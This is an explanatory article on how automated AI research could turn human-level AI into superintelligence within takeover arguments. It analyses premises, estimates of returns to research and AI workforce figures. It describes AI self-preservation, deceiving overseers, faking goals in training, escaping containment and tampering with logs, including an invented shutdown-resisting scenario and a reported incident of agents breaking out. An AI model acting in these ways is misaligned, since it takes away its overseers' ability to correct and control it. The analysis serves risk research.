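# Automated AI research as the step from transformative AI to superintelligence in arguments about AI takeover

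## From human-level AI to superintelligence: the gap in the argument

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against the will of humans, who cannot reverse it. Many recent arguments that this could happen start with AI that is only about as capable as a skilled person. According to these arguments, such AI would take on AI research and produce far more capable successors within months or a few years, and it is the successors that could defeat humanity.

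Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. It is important in arguments about AI takeover because it is the proposed step from transformative AI, which companies are close to building, to superintelligence, which would be much more capable and which nobody has built.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) introduced the term for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk a priority. The definition doesn't specify how intelligent the system must be. A longer version gives several ways to qualify. The AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then remakes the world. For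 about what human workers cost, it could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or the jobs that earned over half of the world's wages. Or it could be something like surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive a transition of that size directly. A surveillance system might meet this standard and be useless at everything else. The bar is still very high. Open Philanthropy stressed in a later note that it meant a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

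In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky narrowed his focus to one kind of transformative AI, which he called a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He imagined developers training separate AIs to write papers, criticise designs and judge results, with "manager" AIs assigning the work. PASTA would also be able to do AI research, since that is a branch of science and technology.

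Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. It may still be faster, cheaper and more numerous than people. Machine abilities do not improve evenly, so the phrase is misleading in suggesting a single level of ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one. An AI that matches skilled people at nearly everything will probably be well past them at some things. Karnofsky expected the same of any system able to do most jobs.

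Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including strategy and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish this meaning. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion matters when the AI consists of many copies.

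An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. In Karnofsky's example, a system receives a positive training signal whenever it gains control over more electric power, because more power usually accompanies advancing technology or making money. The system comes to pursue electricity for its own sake, and its developers might not notice this until the system is quite powerful.

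Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the phrase more common in policy documents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, AI could cause enough disruption that people lose control even if no AI gains it. In a takeover, AI systems gain the control that humans lose. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, refers to the most dramatic version, a "possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems".

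### Why the argument started from transformative AI

From the 2010s, the leading approach to AI was deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on data and feedback. Writers on AI risk in this period could use older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence". Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), observed that these terms all imply that most of the concern should be about human-like or sufficiently general systems. A reader who doubted that anyone would soon reproduce the whole range of human thought could therefore dismiss the concern.

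Karnofsky's term avoids objections based on doubts about machine common sense or consciousness. Those doubts don't matter if AI could transform the world by being extremely good at a few kinds of scientific work. He later wrote that he was partly trying to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over artificial general intelligence, since something narrower would be plenty for his purposes.

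The term also made forecasting easier, because a forecaster can ask when AI will be able to do a given list of jobs without first settling what intelligence is. Transformative AI also has many possible routes, and the chance that at least one works out is at least as high as the chance of any particular one. Karnofsky said this was important to his 2016 estimate of at least a 10% probability within twenty years, though he acknowledged that the number was rough and thought high-certainty forecasts on the matter impossible. By the 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes, he was arguing that PASTA was more likely than not to arrive this century, with a more than 10% chance of arriving within about fifteen years.

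Adopting the weaker premise was sensible, but less follows from it. Even if AI will have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, it doesn't follow that AI could take over, since steam engines changed the world that much without being able to take control of it.

### Where the gap is

A takeover argument must claim at least that the AI systems would try to take control and that they could succeed. Misalignment bears on the first claim, and the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence bears on the second.

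An AI system that can do any office job as well as a competent professional is still some distance from being able to defeat all of humanity. It can write software, draft contracts and run a laboratory's paperwork, but a human with all of those skills could not overthrow a government, let alone every government. People own the buildings where the system runs, supply its electricity, and command armies and police forces. Many capable people already have bad intentions, and none of them has taken over the world.

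Cotra's essay is useful here because it states its assumptions explicitly. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to be a general-purpose scientist, then sets many copies of it to work on research. Most of her argument concerns why the training would push Alex toward deceiving its overseers and eventually seizing control. She assumes, rather than argues, that Magma keeps improving its models past the point where they could defeat all of humanity combined, and that its training method scales that far. Her story does offer some support for this assumption, since the copies increase the supply of top-tier scientific talent by orders of magnitude and fit decades of innovation into months. But she doesn't use it to answer a sceptic who accepts that a model could do the research but doubts that it could defeat humanity.

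There are three ways to fill the gap. Karnofsky gives two of them in his PASTA essay, where he writes that such systems might succeed if they could "outsmart and/or outnumber humans".

The oldest answer is to assume a system far smarter than humans. A superintelligence would be better than any human adviser at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and breaking into computers, so comparing it to a competent professional is no longer reassuring. Bostrom's later account of how a single AI might get far ahead of the rest of the world relies on this answer. It requires an explanation of how human-level AI leads to superintelligence, and the usual one is now automated AI research. The claim that automated AI research would turn human-level AI into superintelligence within months or a few years can be called the acceleration premise. If it is true, human-level systems would be around so briefly that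 their limits would hardly matter, and people would have little time to react. If it is false, the superintelligence has to come from somewhere else or come later.

One answer is that a company can run very many copies of a model it has trained. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research for about the running cost of today's systems, a single leading developer's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Under Bostrom's 1998 definition, this population would not be a superintelligence, just as the scientific community is not. It might still be dangerous. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with human-like skill could defeat humanity if there were enough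 of them. The open questions for this answer are more about coordination and physical power than about intelligence.

**AI systems could gain control piece by piece as people hand it over.** They would not have to defeat anyone. Companies and governments would delegate one decision after another because the AI is cheaper or better, or because their rivals have already done so, until nobody can take the decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "passive" loss of control from the "active" kind, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. A gradual handover fits the passive kind best. It becomes a takeover only if people want control back and the AI systems keep it.

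Actual scenarios combine these elements. In Cotra's story, the copies are numerous, the technology they produce is far beyond what people can follow, and human control loosens after deployment without anyone deciding to give it up. A story that includes all of these can be persuasive without making clear which ones the conclusion depends on. To find out, one can remove an element and see whether the conclusion still follows.

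### Good's machine and today's research companies

The idea that AI would improve AI is much older than deep learning. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the classic version in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*, including the often forgotten condition that the machine would be the last invention humans need make provided that it was "docile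 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine that is superintelligent by definition, so it leaves out the step now in dispute, which is how to get there from human level. In an earlier sketch (Good 1962), people start by building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. They spend a little more to reach "the baby Newton and better", educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. This is closer to the modern argument, though Good still pictured one exceptional machine working on its own design.

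The work inside AI companies looks different, and describing it requires a few terms. Training builds a model by having a computer adjust the numbers inside a neural network, over a huge number of trials, until its outputs score well. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Compute is the computing hardware, and the calculations run on it, used to train AI, run experiments and operate AI systems. Hardware progress means more or better chips, and it usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more out of the chips a company already has. A company can use a software improvement almost immediately.

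In the current version of the argument, a company trains a model and runs many copies of it. Staff give the copies research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and checking the results. What the copies learn goes into training the next model, and copies of that model take over more of the work. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, which needs no additional or better chips, because improved models lead so quickly to improved research.

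This differs from Good's picture in three ways that affect the argument. The work starts with systems at or below human level, so the explosion has to produce superintelligence rather than start from it. It also depends on experiments and training runs, which take compute and time however clever the researcher is. Finally, the copies are alike. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that today's agents are many instances of the same trained model, while repeated self-improvement would need varied inputs. He asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. The question is fair, but the companies don't need a single self-improving machine for the loop to work, as long as new models are better at research than their predecessors often enough and by a wide enough margin.

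Nobody has shown that automating AI research will dramatically accelerate AI progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, and their example of what could cause the acceleration is AI that speeds up AI research. Acceleration is therefore a serious possibility, but an argument for AI takeover can't simply assume it. Some of the published arguments fail without it. Others may still hold because they can rely on the number of AI copies, on a gradual handover of control, or on superintelligence arriving more slowly.

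## The argument from automated research to takeover, premise by premise

Published takeover arguments rarely list all their premises, so a numbered version has to be a reconstruction. It is still worth having. When the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the older argument for an intelligence explosion in steps, his reason was that numbered premises show what an opponent has to deny. His version began with AI at least as intelligent as an average person. This would lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He stopped at superintelligence. An argument for takeover has to continue, and the current one goes roughly like this:

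1. AI systems will come to do all or nearly all AI research.
2. This will greatly speed up AI progress.
3. The faster progress will last until it produces superintelligence.
4. People will not find and fix misalignment in the time available.
5. Misaligned superintelligence could take over, and would.

If all five premises are true, AI systems take control unless something stops the process first. Chalmers called such obstacles "defeaters" and included disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, similarly describes what would happen "by default", if AI companies keep pursuing their short-term interests and nobody coordinates to slow them down.

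Premises 1 to 3 together make up the acceleration premise. It is more demanding than Chalmers's argument, which allowed decades for each step after human-level AI. The acceleration premise allows months or a few years for all the steps together, so someone could accept Chalmers's argument and still reject this premise.

### What the premises claim

Premise 1 can sound obvious or extreme, depending on what "do AI research" means. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, defined the relevant systems as ones that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most capable models. By that standard automated research has already arrived, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought sets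 a much higher bar, requiring AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. The takeover argument needs something close to the higher bar, because the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80% of a project's time, and people do the rest at the old speed, the project can go at most five times as fast, however quick the AI is.

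Premise 2 is that the speed-up is large. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence, Katja Grace (2022) objects that feedback loops run at very different rates. Technology already helps people improve technology, for example, and this isn't considered an explosion. Showing that AI will help build better AI is therefore not enough to support premise 2, which also requires evidence that this particular loop is fast.

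Premise 3 is separate because progress could speed up and then run out. In Forethought's version of this "fizzle", the supply of chips stays fixed once AI can do all the research. Software then improves fast enough to keep AI advancing at about its recent overall pace for a year or so, but the feedback loop never makes it advance faster. Whether progress fizzles depends on the returns to research effort, which must eventually fall because there is a limit to what software can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Forethought sees no good reason to think this limit lies just above the level of a human researcher, but nobody knows where it is.

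Many experts accept that premise 1 is possible but have doubts about what follows. Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, where each system builds a better successor. But Field and colleagues found technical scepticism about explosive growth in 16 of the transcripts.

It is easy to be too confident about a chain like this. Suppose someone gives each of the first three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. Then the acceleration premise has only about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If premises 4 and 5 also get 80% each, the full argument has about a 33% chance. These numbers are invented, but 33% would be alarmingly high, and it would not be the total probability of takeover, because AI could take over in other ways.

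Premise 4 claims that the systems will be dangerously misaligned and that people won't notice and repair this soon enough. Grace doubts the first claim. She thinks an AI that learns human values from examples will probably make errors, but that these could be small enough to be harmless. Image generators, for instance, learned what faces look like well enough that they almost never leave off the nose. She acknowledges a serious exception, which is that a system might understand that it is in training and fake the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. The acceleration premise matters more to the second claim because it determines how much time people have.

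Premise 5 also has two parts: that AI could take over, and that it would. On the first, Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats, and that adding John von Neumann to the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project did not make the project trivial. On the second, she argues that seizing the universe is so hard that almost no human goal makes it worth attempting. She grants that it would likely be easier for an AI, but says nobody has shown that it would be easy enough.

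These are good objections to an argument about AI that is slightly smarter than the smartest person, which is all that Grace means by "superhuman". It is much less clear that they work against an argument about superintelligence, especially if there are millions of copies. Takeover would be easier and less risky for a system that far exceeds every human strategist, so it would be worthwhile for a wider range of goals. Both halves of premise 5 therefore get a lot of their plausibility from premise 3.

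### What fast research adds

Rapid automated research can help a takeover argument in four ways, and a particular argument might use only one of them.

Most obviously, automated research can give AI the power to take over. A misaligned model that finds security flaws about as well as a good human engineer might steal some data before the company shuts it down. If automated research turned that model into a system that finds flaws in any network faster than defenders can repair them, shutting it down might no longer work, because it could copy itself somewhere else. Under the acceleration premise, the first system could become the second before the world has changed much.

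Fast research could also leave people too little time to correct errors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy, thinking no faster than he did in 1962, would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Similarly, an AI company might take six months to work out why a model deceived its testers, and by then be using a model several generations newer, to which the diagnosis might not apply.

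Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. Seventeen of the transcripts mention AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and six mention the concentration of power. Twenty of the researchers ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample was not random, since the team invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. The counts are therefore a better guide to what worries people than to how common each worry is in the field.

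One developer could gain a decisive lead. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leader automates its research and begins to progress at ten times today's pace. Three months later, when the rival reaches the point where the leader automated, the leader is ahead by thirty months of progress at today's pace. That could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to dominate everyone else. But a company would hold this advantage, so the immediate danger is that people will misuse it. The lead supports an argument for AI takeover if the company's best system is misaligned and no rival has anything strong enough to contain it.

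Finally, automated research gives companies a reason to remove humans from oversight. An engineer who approves every change to a model's training might manage ten changes a day. When automated researchers propose a thousand, her review holds up the project, and the company has an incentive to let another model do it. If the reviewing model has the same hidden fault as the models it reviews, nobody is left to catch it. One professor told Field and colleagues that at this stage "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

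The four contributions depend on different premises. The power to win depends on premise 3, because it requires progress to continue to something near superintelligence. Shortage of time depends on premise 2, and could cause trouble even if progress later stalls. A decisive lead also depends on premise 2, and requires a leader that can keep its methods secret for a while. The loss of oversight depends mainly on premise 1. It could happen if AI did nearly all the research but progress were no faster than today, as long as AI researchers were cheaper than people.

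### Why an intelligence explosion might raise risk, and why it might not

Chan and colleagues made similar points in September 2026, in the most prominent recent statement of the danger. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, described three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from advanced AI.

The first concern is that AI capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. An intelligence explosion would bring forward the risks of biological attacks, cyberattacks, job disruption and loss of control over AI, and leave less time to agree to slow down. Defences would not always speed up as much as threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, defence might keep pace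 with attack because both are largely digital, although slow decisions inside human organisations could still hold defenders back. The order of inventions also matters, because a model that can help make a biological weapon might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

The next danger is loss of oversight and control. People who stop doing AI research lose the chance to spot problems and, eventually, their expertise. Misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors, for example by tampering with their training data. They could also escape containment. Chan and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records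 of what they had done. More capable agents might keep running outside their operator's computers, in networks that would be hard to shut down.

The incident is good evidence that containment can fail. But it happened without an intelligence explosion, which suggests that this risk doesn't depend on one.

The last danger is the erosion of checks on power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments cannot restrain an actor that can vastly out-think and out-execute them. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten to strike first. Someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. The winners in these scenarios are mostly human, so this danger supports an argument for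 AI takeover only indirectly.

Chan and colleagues then give reasons why the consequences might be milder, and each of them bears on part of the five-premise argument:

- AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. Society would have more time to respond, and premise 3 would take longer to come true.
- Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, since laboratory experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time. An AI that needs new weapons to win would have to wait for them, which is a problem for premise 5.
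- AI could speed up safety research and help institutions adapt. If it does this well enough, premise 4 is false even though progress is fast.
- Capabilities could spread to many actors, which would help preserve checks on power, and advances that favour defence could make the world more stable. Either would make a decisive lead less likely.

They still conclude that severe outcomes are likely enough to need urgent attention. Some news coverage was less careful about how certain they were. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reports them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later notes, accurately, that they consider one far from certain.

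It is hard to know how much weight to give the signatures, and the argument has to be judged on its premises in any case. Several signatories work at companies that are automating their own research, and they can see evidence that outsiders can't. More sceptical researchers told Field and colleagues that such companies also have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

### The strike-out test

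The five-premise argument needs every one of its premises, but actual takeover arguments may reach their conclusion in more than one way. Grace, for example, summarises the standard case as saying that superhuman AI would either destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or gradually accumulate power and resources. Someone who refutes the rapid scenario still has to answer the gradual one.

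Theorists of argument tell the two structures apart by removing a premise and seeing what remains. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, gives the example of someone who expects ice on the road because it has rained and the temperature is below freezing. These premises are "linked" because if either is removed, the argument fails unless the speaker adds another, such as that temperatures often drop below freezing at this time of year. By contrast, if someone argues that Peter will be a great negotiator because he is smart and likable, removing "smart" still leaves a reason to believe it. Those reasons are "convergent", and a critic has to answer them separately.

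We can apply the same procedure to the acceleration premise by supposing that it is false and keeping the rest of the argument, including any claim that AI systems do the research. We then ask whether the takeover conclusion fails, becomes weaker, or still holds but with takeover happening later. If the argument needs a new premise to support its conclusion, its defender has to state that premise and give evidence for it.

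In an invented version of the argument, a company trains a model that is as good at research as its own scientists. The model has a hidden goal of keeping itself running at any cost. Thousands of copies take over the company's research, and within a year they build a superintelligent successor with the same goal. The successor designs weapons that no army can resist and uses them to make sure that nobody can ever switch it off.

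Without the acceleration premise, the copies still do the research, but a year later the successor is only a little better than the original. It can't design the weapons, and the company can switch it off. The conclusion no longer follows, because superintelligence was the argument's only explanation of how the AI could win.

Suppose the argument had also said that the company rents out millions of copies, and that they run most of the world's power grids, banks and military logistics. Even with the automated research step struck out, the copies might work together to hold those systems hostage. But the case for takeover would be weaker, because someone would have to argue that the copies could coordinate without anyone noticing and that people couldn't take the systems back. The original argument needed neither claim because it included a superintelligent successor.

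Or suppose the argument had said that ordinary research will reach superintelligence in thirty years anyway, and that the hidden goal will still be there. Then the takeover would come later, but people would also have thirty years to study deceptive models and learn to detect them. Premise 4 was much easier to believe when they had only one year. If nobody can explain why the problem would remain unsolved for three decades, the delay also weakens the conclusion.

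## How automated research would speed up AI progress

The acceleration premise relies on a feedback loop between AI research and better AI systems. Such a loop can be very weak. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some who worked at Xerox. Photocopiers were therefore helping to produce better photocopiers, but the effect faded almost immediately. Whether AI would be different depends on how large the AI workforce would be and how quickly it would run out of easy improvements.

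### From one model to a research workforce

Suppose a company has just trained a model that can do every task its researchers do. Training took months on a huge number of chips, which are now available for other work. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so the company can use those chips to run a great many copies at once and have them do its researchers' work.

Some of what automated researchers find reduces the compute needed to run a model. If a copy needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies. This kind of progress can be fast even with human researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report on the software intelligence explosion cites an OpenAI finding that image-recognition software in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the compute it had needed in 2012 for the same results.

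Other discoveries reduce the computation needed for training, so the company can train a more capable model on the chips it already has. Still others give models new abilities, as when developers turned systems that could only continue a piece of text into assistants that answer questions. In each case, the same chips can do more research per day. The company switches to the better model and the cycle starts again without new hardware.

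Research would speed up at first because the company had many more researchers. It might then keep speeding up, because every improvement adds to the workforce. In practice, the initial jump would happen in stages, since AI would take over some tasks before others.

### How many researchers one company could run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One can estimate the size of an AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number needed to do one researcher's daily work.

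In the supplement to their article, Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. They count a day's work as 500,000 tokens, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. The figure for a day's work could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. Their claim that one developer could run "at least millions" of researchers is based on the bottom of that range.

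The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI used both OpenAI's chips and its usage figures to estimate that the company produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It was harder to estimate how many of these tokens equal a day of human work, and Epoch AI combined two approaches. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's output equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

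The leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, and many of them aren't researchers. So even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is about 40 times the human workforce. An older method, which divides a company's compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000 workers, which is still ten times the human workforce.

These comparisons may overstate how much research AI could do. Epoch AI counted workers only for the tasks that AI could already do, which did not include everything a researcher does. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first ones might cost far more. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that such a system would have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand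 people. The company would also have to take the chips away from paying customers and keep some for experiments.

The high running costs of automated research probably wouldn't last. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a system that began a thousand times too expensive would be affordable in under three years, even if automation didn't speed up progress.

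The workforce would also grow far faster than any human one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many copies each year, and that the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. The AI population would therefore grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so the population would grow only tenfold a year, though that estimate is based on progress made mostly by people.

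The size of the speedup is much less certain. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two, though they acknowledge that the guess is speculative. It allows for a lot of wasted effort, since progress would be only three to six times faster with a workforce orders of magnitude larger.

### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

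Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what could happen after the initial jump. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

Now suppose the next doubling takes six papers, because the easy ideas are gone. The two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing down even though the workforce is growing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. In the borderline case, the next doubling takes four papers and the number needed keeps doubling, so each doubling takes two months.

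Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last one. The returns to research effort, r, measure this as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

To derive the general rule, let A be software efficiency, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let C be the total amount of research humans and AIs have ever done. By the definition of r, each doubling of C doubles A r times, so A is proportional to C^r, and C is proportional to A^(1/r).

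Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to A, because A determines how much research the fixed stock of chips can do. The growth rate of C is the research done each month divided by the total so far, so it is proportional to A divided by A^(1/r). The growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of C. Since r is a constant here, this gives:

**pace of progress ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)**

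The pace is the growth rate of software efficiency, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In the exponent, the 1 comes from the growing workforce and the 1/r from ideas getting harder to find. At r = 1 they cancel, so the exponent is 0 and the pace stays the same however efficient the software becomes. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the exponent is positive, and slows when r is below 1, because the exponent is negative.

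| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 35% longer |
| 1 | 2 times as much | the same |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times as much | 21% shorter |
| 3 | 1.3 times as much | 37% shorter |

### What different values of r would mean

At r = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and ten doublings multiply it by about ten. This tenfold increase takes about 3.9 times the doubling time at the starting pace. That is just under two years if efficiency initially doubles every six months, or about four months if it initially doubles every month.

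At r = 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore rises about thirtyfold in about ten months, and much more slowly after that.

A feedback loop that slows down can still produce a lot of progress if it starts fast enough. Eth and Davidson also work out a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. Efficiency then doubles 30 times in the first year, which they count as about five years of progress at today's rate. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year. An r below 1 is therefore compatible with the acceleration premise, but it means that AI would have to reach superintelligence during the initial burst or else wait for more chips or slower research.

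The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work in a month. Human researchers often don't, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. Chan and colleagues allow for this with another number, λ (lambda), such that doubling the workforce multiplies monthly research output by 2^λ. The exponent then becomes λ(1 − 1/r). The value of r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while λ determines how strongly, so both the explosion and the fizzle are milder if λ is below 1.

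Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months, using averages of published estimates, with λ at 1.40 and r at about 1.4. They start from an estimated doubling time of 4.5 months for software progress today, so the calculation leaves out any initial jump from the larger workforce.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, even though extra researchers might be expected to get in one another's way. With the same r, the calculation gives about 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. All of these results are compatible with "months or a few years", but the longest would leave people much more time to react.

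### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r for human research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every year while cumulative effort doubled every two years, r would be 2. Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research.

Eth and Davidson make a very rough estimate of this kind for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This suggests an r of about 4, though they say readers should be especially skeptical of this estimate.

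They put more weight on earlier work by Epoch AI, especially on computer vision, the field of getting computers to interpret images. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published relevant papers. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4.

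Epoch AI's central estimates for four other areas were more scattered:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a way of finding the best solution under a set of constraints
- 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem

These estimates are weaker evidence about modern AI because the chess programs, linear programming and logic solvers mostly didn't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns data rather than compute.

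Eth and Davidson's own best guess for r is about 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the estimates because it allows for improvements that training efficiency leaves out. Developers can get more from a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to use tools, and models gain abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two. It is reasonable to adjust r upward for them, but the size of the adjustment is largely guesswork. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the same organisation in the same month, were more cautious and gave roughly even odds that the loop would make progress accelerate.

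*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) gives the most useful newer estimates. It covers language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, and uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the dividing line of 1. The intervals for the other two fields include 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

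Papers are a poor measure of research inside a company that publishes little, so Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that each year its compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 and its staff by about 2.3, while language models became about three times as efficient to train. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending. Those figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

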